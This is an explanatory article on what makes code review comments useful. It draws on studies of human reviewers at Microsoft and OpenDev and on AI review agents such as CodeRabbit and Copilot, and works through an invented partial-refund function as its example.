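# What makes automated review comments useful

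## Review comments, automated reviewers and the meaning of "useful"

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM set out a formal version, the code inspection, in which a group met and went through the code line by line. These meetings took a lot of time, and many organisations have since moved to a lighter form in which reviewers open the change in a review tool when it suits them and write comments beside the code. Software now writes a large and growing share of those comments. Many of them are correct but not worth the time they take to read, so it matters what makes a comment useful.

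### How a change passes through review

The unit of work is the pull request, a set of code changes that an author submits for review before anyone merges it into the project. The author may be a person or an AI agent. Reviewers see the change as a diff, which shows the lines added, removed or altered. The author chooses the reviewers, or a tool picks them by rule of thumb, as *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes.

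A reviewer can comment on a particular line or on the whole pull request. Replies to a line comment form a thread beneath it. The author replies there, uploads a revision (a new version of the change), or does both, and the reviewer looks again. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a reviewer submits each review with one of three decisions listed in GitHub's *Pull request reviews*: "comment" gives feedback without a verdict, "approve" means the change is ready to merge, and "request changes" marks something the author should address before merging. Administrators can require approvals before merging.

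Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, according to GitHub's *About pull request reviews*, but they can mark a thread as resolved. The person whose code was criticized may therefore also close the thread containing the criticism.

### What review is for

Programmers tend to say they review code to find bugs. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird compared that answer with what reviewers at Microsoft wrote. They observed and interviewed 17 developers and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Of the programmers, 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing.

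Bacchelli and Bird then sorted 570 review comments by content. Only 14% concerned defects, and most of those dealt with small logic errors, such as a condition that fails in a corner case. Five of the 570 comments concerned security. Evolvability comments, which address how easy the code is to read, change or maintain, made up 29%. The second-largest category was understanding, in which reviewers asked why a change was there and authors explained. Interviewees also valued review because it spread knowledge of the code through the team and kept everyone aware of what was changing.

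The evidence for those social benefits is weaker than the comment counts because it rests mostly on what people said. The counts may also understate defects and overstate discussion, since the sample included only threads with at least two comments and so missed every case where a reviewer reported a bug and the author fixed it without replying. Still, the interviews were consistent with the counts and suggest a cause. Finding defects required more understanding of the change than any other goal, and reviewers who lacked that understanding fell back on formatting and obvious errors.

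Bird also co-wrote the 2026 study by Newman and colleagues, which surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company where AI tools were ubiquitous. Among those who could compare review before and after AI-assisted coding, 62% agreed that it now felt less like mentoring, and 71% said their own reviewing had moved towards intent and design. They split almost evenly on whether review still helped them keep up with the codebase. A reviewer that only looks for bugs therefore serves just one purpose of review, and a comment may be useful for another purpose even if it leads to no code change.

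### Linters, review agents and critics

The oldest automated reviewers are static analysers, programs that examine source code for possible problems without running it. A linter is a simple one that checks code against fixed rules of style and common error. In 2014 the "goto fail" bug made widely used encryption software accept invalid security certificates. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, a Google linter that only checks for braces after each `if` would have caught it. Other analysers search a program's structure for patterns that usually mean a mistake. By January 2018 Google was running such tools on about 50,000 changes a day and showing the results next to human comments in its review tool. A person writes each rule, and usually its message, in advance.

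A review agent is an AI system that reads a code change and writes its own comments on it. Because it uses a large language model, it can raise issues that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can also be wrong in ways that nobody foresaw. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one popular agent, CodeRabbit, works. It copies the project, maps how the parts of the code depend on one another, and runs more than 25 linters and security scanners. The model then uses the results, along with past issues and stored feedback from developers, to write comments on particular lines. GitHub's own agent, Copilot, accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

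A separate line of work, on training AI models, uses critics, which are models that point out faults in another model's output, whether or not that output is code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built CriticGPT at OpenAI because the people who graded ChatGPT's answers were missing errors. CriticGPT takes a question and an answer and returns comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer, much as a review comment is attached to a line of a diff. On code with naturally occurring errors, human raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the human reader with a second model and trained the critic on how well that model corrected its code after receiving the feedback.

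The code under review may come from a coding agent, an AI system that writes or revises code, and this affects what the reviewer posts. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, a 2026 study of agents reviewing agents, found that CodeRabbit labelled 35.0% of its comments on pull requests by Anthropic's Claude Code as suggestions to restructure code, against 10.5% on those by Copilot. A review agent's measured usefulness on one author's code may therefore not apply to another's.

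### Why review became the bottleneck

AI has made writing code faster, but people don't read it any faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output of merged pull requests. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The rate at which developers later reversed changes did not rise, though that is a coarse measure of quality.

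Each automated comment takes up some of the reader's already limited attention. Newman and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI for review had less trouble keeping up, and 53% of respondents said that AI comments were too wordy or complex at least half the time.

### The refund pull request

A small invented case makes it easier to see how comments differ. An online shop wants its support staff to be able to give partial refunds. The refund pull request adds this function:

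```python
12  def refund(order, amount):
13      if amount <= 0:
14          raise ValueError("Amount must be positive")
15      if amount > order.total:
16          raise ValueError("Refund excedes order total")
17      gateway.send_refund(order.payment_id, amount)
18      order.refunded += amount
19      order.save()
```

The function turns down a refund larger than the order, sends the money through a payment company and records the sum. A review agent posts five comments:

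- The exact comment, on line 15, explains that the check ignores earlier refunds, so that staff could refund 80 dollars twice on a 100-dollar order. It includes a suggested fix, replacement code that the author can apply directly: `if amount > order.total - order.refunded:`.
- The vague comment, at the top of the page, concerns the same bug. It reads: "Refund validation may not cover all cases. Consider reviewing this logic."
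- The false alarm, on line 17, warns that `order.payment_id` could be empty and crash the call. The shop's database does not allow an order without a payment number, so the problem does not exist.
- The email remark, on line 19, observes that the function sends the customer no email. This is true, and the author intended it, because the payment company already sends one.
- The spelling nitpick, on line 16, points out that "excedes" should be "exceeds". A nitpick is a correct remark about something too minor to matter much.

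None of the five mentions another fault, which is that line 17 sends the money before line 19 saves the record. If saving fails, the shop has paid a refund it has no record of.

### Four senses of "useful"

Researchers have not agreed on what makes a comment useful. Ahmed and Eisty (2026), in *Characterizing the Usefulness of Code Review Comments in Scientific Software*, trace the definitions back to 2014, when one group compared a comment's wording with the code author's description of the change. In a 2015 study at Microsoft, developers rated comments, and the researchers then looked for nearby code changes. A broader definition from 2023, which *Exploring the Advances in Identifying Useful Code Review Comments* (2023) attributes to Turzo and Bosu, also includes comments that the code author acknowledges as good or keeps for later.

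A review comment can be useful in at least four senses. It is helpful if the code's author judges it so. It is acted on if the author changes the code in response. It leads to a repair if that change removes a real problem. It is worthwhile if its benefit exceeds the time and effort of reading and checking it.

An author can find a comment helpful without changing any code, as when a question reveals work to do next month. Studies that look only for code changes miss this. *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (2018) classed 44.47% of 1,116 comments as non-useful because no code change followed. Many of the questions that Bacchelli and Bird categorized as understanding would fail that test.

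A change to the code, in turn, may not repair anything. Suppose the refund pull request's author does not know the database rule, believes the false alarm and adds a check for an empty payment number. The author is grateful and the code has changed, but the original code had no such fault. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed had even seen people introduce new problems by following plausible but senseless AI comments.

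Repairs can also be partial or temporary. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should accept only positive quantities, where the reviewer has noticed that it accepts −3. The next revision only reformats the code, but that is enough to make the comment outdated. Another revision rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A later one gets the rule right, and the one after that accepts zero again. Only one of these revisions fully fixes the problem, but a test that used only −3 would pass from the partial repair onwards. A resolved thread doesn't show that the problem was fixed either. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) began to let people give a reason when they resolve a Copilot comment: "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". Without a reason, a resolved thread could mean any of these.

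A comment's value depends on what it saves and how much effort it takes to check. The exact comment takes a minute to verify and could save the shop money. To get the same benefit from the vague comment, the author would have to find the bug again unaided. McAleese and colleagues compare two critiques of one faulty program. The first correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim, while the second makes two minor quibbles and no errors. They call the partly wrong critique "arguably more useful", which is hard to dispute if the false claim is quick to dismiss. Weighing benefit against effort also gives a rule for which findings to post.

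The table gives one plausible outcome for each comment on the refund pull request.

| Comment | Correct | Helpful to the author | Acted on | Leads to a repair | Worth its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact comment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Vague comment | yes | no | no | no | no |
| False alarm | no | yes, by mistake | yes | no | no |
| Email remark | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Spelling nitpick | yes | no | yes | yes, a trivial one | barely |

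Correctness is a fifth property. The vague comment and the email remark are both correct, but neither is useful in any of the four senses. The same happens with large numbers of automated warnings. In 2009 hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing warnings from FindBugs, a static analyser for Java. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* records that they reviewed 3,954 warnings, filed bug reports for 44% of them and fixed 16%. Many of the warnings described actual bugs that were not important enough to fix.

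An incorrect comment can still do some good. A Google analyser flags calls named `contains` because the programmer may have meant to look up a key rather than a value. Even when the programmer did mean the value and the warning is wrong, switching to the equivalent `containsValue` makes the code clearer. Google therefore judges its analysers by "effective false positives", the findings on which developers took no positive action, whether or not the findings were correct.

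Developers' replies to CodeRabbit show both kinds of failure. Lin and colleagues examined 31,073 of its comments that received replies and found that developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%. Some rejected comments were invalid, like the false alarm, and others conflicted with the author's intent or the project's practices, like the email remark. These percentages do not describe CodeRabbit's comments in general, because only about 9% of those in the selected projects received a reply, and fixes that authors applied without replying are not counted.

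### Precision and recall

Tests of automated reviewers usually measure precision and recall, both of which are based on correctness. A finding is a possible problem that the reviewer has identified. Precision is the share of posted findings that are correct, and recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer finds.

On the refund pull request, four of the agent's five comments are correct, so its precision is 80%. The change contains three real problems: the excess refund, the payment that may go unrecorded and the misspelling. The agent found two of them, so its recall is about 67%. The exact comment and the vague comment count separately towards precision but only once towards recall, because they concern the same bug.

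Improving one measure tends to worsen the other. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques covered more of the real problems but were also more likely to contain invented bugs and nitpicks.

Some sources count a finding towards precision only if it was worth posting. If only the exact comment and the spelling nitpick were worth posting, the same review has a precision of 40%. For a team that does not want comments about spelling, its precision is 20%.

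## Which human comments authors find useful

The fullest evidence on which human review comments authors find useful comes from Microsoft, where more than 50,000 employees reviewed code through a tool in early 2015. For *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), Bosu, Greiler and Bird interviewed a few authors there about comments their code had received, built a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes) to reproduce such judgements, and ran it on about 1.5 million comments. The definition of "useful" changed between these stages, so a percentage from one stage does not apply to the next.

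### Seven authors and 145 comments

Seven developers from four Microsoft projects each gave a half-hour interview. The interviewer showed each developer 20 to 25 comments, picked at random from recent reviews of that developer's code. The developers rated each comment as useful, somewhat useful or not useful, explained the rating and assigned the comment to a category. They rated almost 69% of the 145 comments as useful or somewhat useful.

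Authors valued reports of functional defects most, and rated the majority of them as useful. They particularly liked it when a reviewer knew of a corner case or running environment that they did not. Authors new to a team also liked being told about its conventions, designs and preferred programming interfaces.

Authors rated evolvability comments lower. Comments on documentation, layout, code organisation or the choice of approach received more than 60% of the "somewhat useful" ratings. Some authors called nitpicks useful and others called them somewhat useful, explaining that fixing them was not essential but made the project easier to maintain in the long run. The spelling nitpick on the refund pull request might therefore have received a middling rating at Microsoft, at least if it came from a colleague.

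Most of the comments that authors rated "not useful" were false alarms or comments outside the standard categories. The latter included praise and questions that reviewers asked to understand the code. Authors also gave this rating to comments about future work, a few of which concerned old code in the same file as the change. They found most design discussions and suggestions for better error messages useful.

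Bosu and colleagues interviewed seven people and stopped when they heard nothing new. Seven people are enough to learn the reasons behind a rating, but too few to conclude much about Microsoft as a whole from the 69% figure.

### The nearby-change signal

The researchers needed more examples than the interviews had given them to train a classifier, so they read another 844 comments from five products (Azure, Bing, Exchange, Office and Visual Studio). They judged each comment themselves, using the replies, the later versions of the code and what authors had said in the interviews. This time they used only two classes and counted "somewhat useful" comments as "useful". When all three researchers judged the same hundred comments, they disagreed on three. That shows they applied their rules consistently, though the authors who received the comments might still have disagreed with them.

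The interviews had suggested that authors usually change the code near a useful comment, which a program can detect. Bosu and colleagues followed each commented line through later revisions and checked for changes within distances of zero to ten lines. A distance of one line worked best. Of the comments with a change that close, 88% were useful (precision), and 78% of all useful comments had such a change (recall).

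The refund pull request shows how the signal goes wrong. Suppose the author corrects only the spelling on line 16. The signal counts the spelling nitpick as useful, but also the exact comment on line 15 and the false alarm on line 17, because each is one line from the edit. It misses a comment on line 12 that asks for a test if the author writes the test in another file. One Microsoft manager wanted to know of a comment, "did it result in a change that wouldn't have been there before", but the signal can only show that there was a change.

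Thread status was the next best clue to whether a comment was useful. Of the comments marked "Won't Fix", 92% were not useful, while about 80% of those marked "Resolved" or "Closed" were. Teams used these labels as they pleased, and some authors chose "Won't Fix" for good comments they meant to deal with later. This is one reason status alone is a flawed measure of usefulness.

Of the comments the author never replied to, 88% were useful, compared with 49% of those the author did reply to. An author who agrees with a comment often just makes the change, while a mistaken comment or a question needs an answer. Lin and colleagues found a 56.3% rejection rate among CodeRabbit comments with replies. If developers treat a review agent as Microsoft's authors treated their colleagues, the rate for all CodeRabbit comments is lower.

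Wording was slightly related to usefulness. "Fix", "remove", "please" and "should" were more common in useful comments, and "why", "which" and "how" were more common in the others. Tone seemed to matter too, since 57% of the comments that a language tool scored as extremely negative were useful, compared with about 79% of neutral or mildly negative ones. The tone result deserves little weight, because the tool placed 51% of Microsoft's comments in its most negative class, but *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* applied it to another company's comments and found none that were negative.

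The finished classifier was a decision tree, which sorts comments through a series of simple tests. The first and most important test was whether a change had followed within one line of the comment, and the second most important was thread status. The tree also used the length of the thread, the revision number and the tone. It misclassified about 16.6% of the comments held back from training.

Five developers, three of whom had not taken part in the interviews, then rated 125 comments on their own recent changes and found 97 useful. The tree classified 91 of those 97 as useful, along with 14 of the 28 that the developers had not found useful. Its accuracy was 84%, compared with 78% for a program that classified every comment as useful.

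### What 1.5 million comments showed

Bosu and colleagues used the decision tree to classify 1,496,340 comments from 190,050 reviews, and it labeled 65.5% useful. Across the five products, the share ranged from 63.3% for Exchange to 68.6% for Azure. No code author had rated these comments, so "useful" here mostly means that a nearby change followed the comment, with some correction from the thread's status.

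The largest difference was between reviewers who had reviewed the file before and those who had not. The tree classed 65–71% of the experienced reviewers' comments as useful, depending on the product, but only 32–37% of the first-time reviewers'. The share rose until a reviewer had seen the file about five times, then levelled off at 70–80%. Having changed the file before helped less, raising the share from 60% to 71% at Bing but only from 62% to 63% at Exchange. People who had changed a file ten times did no better than those who had changed it once.

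Bosu and colleagues suggest that first-time reviewers do not know the design, and so ask questions and report problems that do not exist. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that part of the gap comes from how usefulness was measured. Newcomers to a file have good reason to ask questions, and the tree rates questions lower because they seldom lead to a change. The figures do not separate newcomers' reasonable questions from their mistakes.

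Time at the company showed a similar but weaker pattern. Reviewers in their first three months had the lowest share of useful comments, and after a year they did about as well as longer-serving colleagues. At Visual Studio the share rose from 60% to 70% over that year, while Exchange showed no steady trend. Comments from reviewers on the author's team were about as likely to be useful as comments from other reviewers.

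The share of useful comments also fell as changes touched more files, perhaps because reviewers skim large changes or need to ask more about them. If the tree makes more mistakes on large changes than on small ones, those mistakes could account for some of the decline. The researchers saw no reason to expect this but had not tested it. Comments on ordinary source code were useful more often (70%) than comments on build files (65%), which control how the program is put together.

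### Open-source developers disagree about questions

Eight years later, Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, studied a large open-source community formerly known as OpenStack. They sorted 2,500 randomly chosen comments from its Nova project into 18 categories. They counted a comment as useful if the code's author acknowledged the problem, made the suggested change or explicitly postponed it. About 77% of the comments met this standard, which was more generous about postponed changes than the Microsoft interviewees were.

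They also surveyed the community's developers and received 160 usable responses to 3,178 delivered invitations. Respondents first gave each category up to five stars based on a short definition. They then saw screenshots of 32 real comments, two for each category, and rated each comment out of ten as if they were the code's author. The table shows the average of the two ratings, on a five-point scale, for ten of the categories.

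| Type of comment | Average rating | Share of the 2,500 comments |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrongly built function | 4.38 | 0.5% |
| Validation of input | 4.16 | 3.7% |
| Logical error | 4.11 | 2.3% |
| Different approach | 4.00 | 8.5% |
| Question | 3.99 | 13.6% |
| Design discussion | 3.87 | 3.6% |
| Documentation | 3.73 | 33.3% |
| Naming | 3.43 | 3.5% |
| Praise | 3.03 | 4.2% |
| Visual layout of the code | 2.92 | 3.9% |

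As at Microsoft, functional comments ranked first, but they were scarce, while a third of all comments concerned documentation. Ratings also varied within a category, so a reviewer that posts only the highest-rated kinds of comment can still post unimportant ones. Respondents rated logical errors 4.51 when they read the definition but only 3.71 when they saw two examples, and some evidently thought those particular errors minor. The rating for validation rose from 3.81 to 4.50.

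OpenDev's developers rated questions almost as highly as suggestions for a different approach, which is the clearest disagreement with Microsoft's authors. Microsoft's authors judged questions that colleagues had put to them, whereas OpenDev's developers judged a definition and two examples that the researchers had picked for their clarity. Typical questions may be less welcome than such clear examples. Opinion also varies within companies. Turzo and Bosu cite a partial replication of the Microsoft study at another company, where developers had mixed views on questions, praise and documentation. Turzo and Bosu also list design discussion as a disagreement with Microsoft, but the Microsoft interviewees mostly found it useful.

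In response to an open-ended survey question about what makes a review useful, 44.4% of respondents mentioned finding defects and 42.5% mentioned improving the code. Language came up in 28.1% of responses, from people who wanted comments to be respectful, understandable and constructive, with concrete examples. The Microsoft classifier could hardly detect these qualities except through its doubtful measure of tone.

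### How far reviewer experience matters

Turzo and Bosu also tested how 15 features of the reviewer and the change were related to a comment's usefulness score. They gave each of the 2,500 comments a zero if they had judged it not useful, and otherwise the survey's average rating for examples of its category.

Reviewers who had contributed more code to the project wrote higher-scoring comments. Neither experience with the particular file nor the number of files in the change made a detectable difference. Reviewers who had been with the project longer wrote slightly lower-scoring comments, the reverse of the Microsoft result. Turzo and Bosu attributed this to casual contributors who had joined years earlier and written little code since, a group with no real counterpart among Microsoft's staff. Scores were also lower when the author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's work, and when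 the review took a long time.

Together, these features explained very little of the difference in scores. The model's R², a measure of fit that would be 1 if perfect, was 0.026. The scores were also crude, because a trivial remark about documentation received the same score as an important one.

A third set of data, the 1,116 commercial comments from *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience*, falls between the two. A comment counted as useful if a change followed within ten lines of it. The reviewer had reviewed the file before in 87.2% of the useful cases and 84.5% of the others, a far smaller difference than Microsoft's. Reviewers had changed the file before slightly less often in the useful cases (46.1%) than in the others (49.0%).

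Knowing the project probably helps a reviewer write useful comments, since some form of experience was linked to usefulness in all three studies. The doubling in usefulness that Microsoft saw after a reviewer's first look at a file has not appeared elsewhere, so it is not established as a general rule of code review.

### Predicting usefulness from the text

A tool that could recognise a poor comment before it is posted would save the author's time. The Microsoft tree cannot do this because it relies on what happens afterwards. RevHelper, a program trained on the same 1,116 commercial comments, instead predicts usefulness at the moment of posting, from the comment's text and the reviewer's experience.

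The useful comments in that collection shared more words with the changed code than the others did, and code terms made up more of their text. They were no easier to read. They also didn't contain significantly fewer questions, which conflicts with the Microsoft interviews and suggests that questions at this company often led to changes.

These differences were too small to predict usefulness well. RevHelper was right 56.6% of the time using text alone, while calling every comment useful would have been right 55.4% of the time. Using only the reviewer's experience gave 65.4%, and the best combination gave 66.1%. On 366 new comments, RevHelper was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.6% for calling them all useful. However, RevHelper did identify some of the non-useful comments, which calling every comment useful cannot do.

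Larger language models have improved on this, but unevenly. In *Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?*, Ahmed and Eisty (2025) tested many methods of predicting usefulness from a comment's text, using the RevHelper and OpenDev collections and one from Google's Chromium project. In the Chromium collection, a comment counted as useful if the code's author had clicked "Done". Training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on labelled examples worked best. The table compares its accuracy with that of the earlier predictors.

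| Predictor and test data | Information used | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "useful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tree, authors' own ratings | mostly later events | 84% | 78% |
| RevHelper, original comments | text | 56.6% | 55.4% |
| RevHelper, original comments | text and experience | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| RevHelper, new comments | text and experience | 65.0% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o, RevHelper's comments | text | about 63% | about 59% |
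| GPT-4o, Chromium | text | about 86% | about 79% |
| GPT-4o, OpenDev | text | about 84% | about 82% |

The narrow margins are typical. *Exploring the Advances in Identifying Useful Code Review Comments*, which reviews work up to 2023, reports that published predictors beat a baseline that always answers "useful" by about 6 to 10 percentage points.

Patterns learned from one project also failed to carry over to others. Ahmed and Eisty tested this with a simpler model that looks only at which words a comment contains. They scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. It scored between 0.17 and 0.23 on the project it was trained on, and between −0.04 and 0.15 on the others. The word "nit", which reviewers use to label their own nitpicks, made the model trained on Chromium more likely to rate a comment useful and the one trained on OpenDev less likely to. Some of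 this conflict may come from the labels, since each dataset defined usefulness differently and none relied on ratings by the code authors.

Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, but a comment's usefulness depends partly on facts outside its text. The false alarm on the refund pull request, for example, would be correct if the shop's database allowed orders without a payment number. The text also doesn't show whether the author already knew about the problem, had left it that way on purpose or had time to deal with it. So a predictor needs the code, the project around it and some idea of what the author was trying to do.

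### Comments that teach someone else

All these studies measure usefulness to the author, through ratings or the changes the author makes, so they may undervalue comments that benefit other people. A reviewer who asks why a check exists learns something from the answer, and so may a colleague who reads the thread. The author already knew the answer, so they gain nothing and rate the question as not useful. Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees valued this spread of knowledge, and a quarter of OpenDev's respondents mentioned it when asked what makes a review useful.

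Bosu and colleagues accept that such questions may help the reviewer, but argue that comments are mainly for the author, who has to act on them and is the only person who knows whether they helped. They also see improving the change as the main purpose of review. They would still have teams keep reviewers whose comments score badly. They recommend including inexperienced people in reviews so that they can learn, alongside one or two experienced reviewers who can give the author what the change needs.

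This is a good reason to ask authors what helped them, but it does not show that the remaining third of comments was wasted, because nobody in these studies measured what reviewers or colleagues learned. Turzo and Bosu considered knowledge sharing but left it out of their scores because an outsider cannot judge it from a single comment. They add that a question can be a sign that the code is unclear, in which case the author can benefit from it too.

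The objection is weaker when the reviewer is a program. A new colleague who hears why a check exists may remember it the next time they open the file. A review agent can use the explanation later only if it stores it, as CodeRabbit does with developers' feedback. Otherwise, the time the author spent explaining the code can help only colleagues who happen to read the thread.

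## Length, location and suggested fixes in AI-written comments

The makers of a review agent decide how long its comments are, which lines it attaches them to and whether it offers replacement code. Researchers have compared tens of thousands of AI-written comments to see how these choices relate to what code authors do next. Of the three, offering replacement code has the clearest link to what authors do. GitHub has let reviewers include replacement code in their comments since 2018, according to *Suggestion Bot* (2023). An author who applies a suggested fix there commits it straight to the pull request.

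### Resolution rates of three agents

For *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues collected 54,713 comments from 341 Python projects on GitHub. The comments came from three agents: Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and the agent built into the code editor Cursor. Each project had at least 1,000 pull requests and 50 contributors. They counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its thread as resolved.

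| Agent | Resolution rate | Comments resolved | Comments posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 72.9% | 33,265 | 45,668 |
| Cursor | 67.2% | 4,554 | 6,778 |
| Codex | 54.8% | 1,242 | 2,267 |

Of Copilot's comments, 72.9% were resolved. Copilot wrote about 85% of all resolved comments, mainly because it wrote most of the comments overall. The paper's abstract is easy to misread because it puts 72.9% in brackets after saying that Copilot accounts for the majority of resolved comments.

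The agents comment on different things, so the rates can't be used to rank them by quality. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Documentation (20%) and suggestions for a different approach (22%) were each more common among Copilot's resolved comments.

### Which comments people acted on

Cynthia and colleagues looked for what successful comments had in common. They called a comment useful if a person had resolved it or replied that the change was done, and left out comments that only an AI agent had resolved. By this definition, 71% of the comments were useful. The share was higher for evolvability comments (74%) than for functional ones (67%), which may explain some of Copilot's lead.

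Of the comments with a suggested fix, 75.5% were useful, compared with 64.6% of those without one. Comments with a fix might also be shorter or clearer, so the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic relates to a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others fixed. The odds ratio for a suggested fix was 1.62, meaning that comments with a fix had 1.62 times the odds of being useful. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 64.6% corresponds to odds of about 1.82. Multiplying 1.82 by 1.62 gives odds of 2.95, or a probability of about 75%, so the other characteristics in the model explain very little of the gap.

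| Characteristic | All comments | Functional | Evolvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested fix | 1.62 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Length (logarithmic scale) | 0.93 | 0.86 | not significant |
| Conciseness, per point | 1.06 | not significant | 1.08 |
| Relevance, per point | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Clarity, per point | 1.02 | not significant | 1.03 |
| Cites a rule | 1.14 | not significant | 1.10 |
| States a benefit | 1.09 | 1.07 | not significant |
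| Gives an example | 1.08 | not significant | not significant |
| Contains any explanation | 0.59 | not significant | 0.58 |

Length made little difference to whether a comment was useful. The median useful comment had 356 characters and the median comment that nobody acted on had 405, which Cynthia and colleagues class as a negligible difference. The difference was larger for functional comments (480 against 634) and absent for evolvability comments. If the regression uses natural logarithms, doubling the length of a functional comment multiplies its odds of being useful by about 0.90, which would lower a 70% chance to about 68%.

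This is weaker evidence for long comments than it looks, because resolution doesn't measure reading time, which led half of Newman and colleagues' respondents to complain about wordiness. A comment that ends in a fix counts the same whether it takes ten seconds or five minutes to read. Longer critiques also tend to contain more false alarms.

A language model, Llama 3.1, scored each comment from one to ten for conciseness, relevance and clarity. Useful comments had a median of 7 for conciseness and the others had 6, while the two groups had the same medians for relevance and clarity. Clear writing may still matter to people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) measured readability on a 100-point scale and found averages of 43 to 44 for AI comments and 67 to 73 for human ones. If nearly all AI comments are hard to read, comparing them with each other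 will not reveal much about the value of readability.

Cynthia and colleagues also sorted explanations into seven types: rules, examples, scenarios, warnings of future consequences, opinions, statements of the current problem and benefits of the change. Comments that gave rules, benefits or examples were taken up slightly more often. The low odds ratio for containing any explanation comes from a comparison with only 653 comments that had none, 83.7% of which were useful. Most of those 653 concerned documentation, layout or naming, where the reason is usually obvious, so the ratio is not good evidence that agents should stop giving reasons. Comments with two types of explanation did slightly better (71.7%) than those with one (68.7%), and the few with four or more did worse (65.0%).

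These factors leave most of the variation unexplained. The model's AUC was 0.58, so it would rate a useful comment above one that wasn't useful 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Copilot wrote 86% of the comments, and there were too few from Cursor and Codex to fit separate models, so the odds ratios may not hold for agents other than Copilot. The outcome measure is also imprecise, because a closed thread does not show that the code was fixed. Alenezi points out this weakness in studies that rely on thread status.

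### Why authors left comments unresolved

The agents left 15,652 comments that stayed unresolved, and only 1,056 of those received a reply. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of the threads where a developer replied and sorted them by what the developer said.

| Developer's response | Threads |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment without marking it resolved | 114 |
| The code is that way by design | 112 |
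| The suggestion is incorrect | 67 |
| Disagrees with the agent or questions its claim | 39 |
| Needs further discussion | 36 |
| Hands the work to an agent or a colleague | 31 |
| Puts the change off | 25 |
| Accepts the drawback as a trade-off | 19 |
| The code already deals with the problem | 12 |
| Dismisses the comment as worthless | 11 |
| No category | 4 |

Almost a quarter of these threads were not rejections, so resolution rates undercount the comments that worked.

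Intended design was the most common reason for real rejections, with 112 cases. In 64 of them, the code met a project constraint that the agent had no access to. In 37, the agent had flagged behaviour that the developers wanted, such as an alert that stays on the screen until the next page load. The other 11 were matters of taste. The email remark on the refund pull request belongs in the intended-design group. Editing the remark would not make it useful, because the agent lacked the information that the payment company already sends an email. The false alarm belongs with the 67 incorrect suggestions, four of which included made-up claims about the code.

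Experience affected which reason people gave. Cynthia and colleagues counted the most active fifth of each project's developers as core developers. Core developers cited intended design in 29% of their threads, compared with 17% for other developers. They cited incorrect suggestions less often, in 11% of threads compared with 19%. People who know a project well can explain why its code looks odd, while someone newer may take the agent's advice and undo a decision they didn't know about.

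### Comments on a block, a file or a whole pull request

In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) looked at the code itself rather than relying on thread status. They gathered 22,326 comments from 16 AI review actions, which are add-ons that run inside GitHub.

Some actions post a single comment about the whole pull request, others post one per changed file, and the most precise attach each comment to a hunk, a continuous block of changed lines. ChatGPT-CodeReview, the most widely used, comments on each file but attaches its comment to the last changed block, regardless of where the problem is, so the author has to work out which lines the comment refers to.

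Sun and colleagues used two language models to decide whether a comment had led to a change. The first, GPT-4.1, checked the comment against the code under review to see whether it contained a specific problem or suggestion, which ruled out advice such as "test thoroughly". The second, o3-mini, compared the reviewed file with the merged file to check whether the author had dealt with the suggestion, fully or in part. If the file had not changed, the comment counted as not addressed. On 150 comments that people had labelled, the method's verdict on whether the author had addressed the comment was right about 91.5% of the time.

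Unlike the nearby-change signal from the Microsoft study, this method can ignore unrelated edits beside a comment and catch fixes further down the file. It still misses fixes in other files.

The researchers applied the method to English comments on merged pull requests. Only four of the actions had enough such comments, and the researchers compared them with human comments from the same projects.

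| Source | Attached to | Comments | Addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | whole file | 2,831 | 4.2% |
| code-review-gpt | whole file | 773 | 0.9% |
| CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer | block | 713 | 19.2% |
| ai-codereviewer | block | 169 | 6.5% |
| People | line or block | 1,166 | 60.0% |

Comments on whole pull requests seem to have done worst. Sun and colleagues read 30 of them and found only one that the pull request's author had partly followed. That comment specified the code to use.

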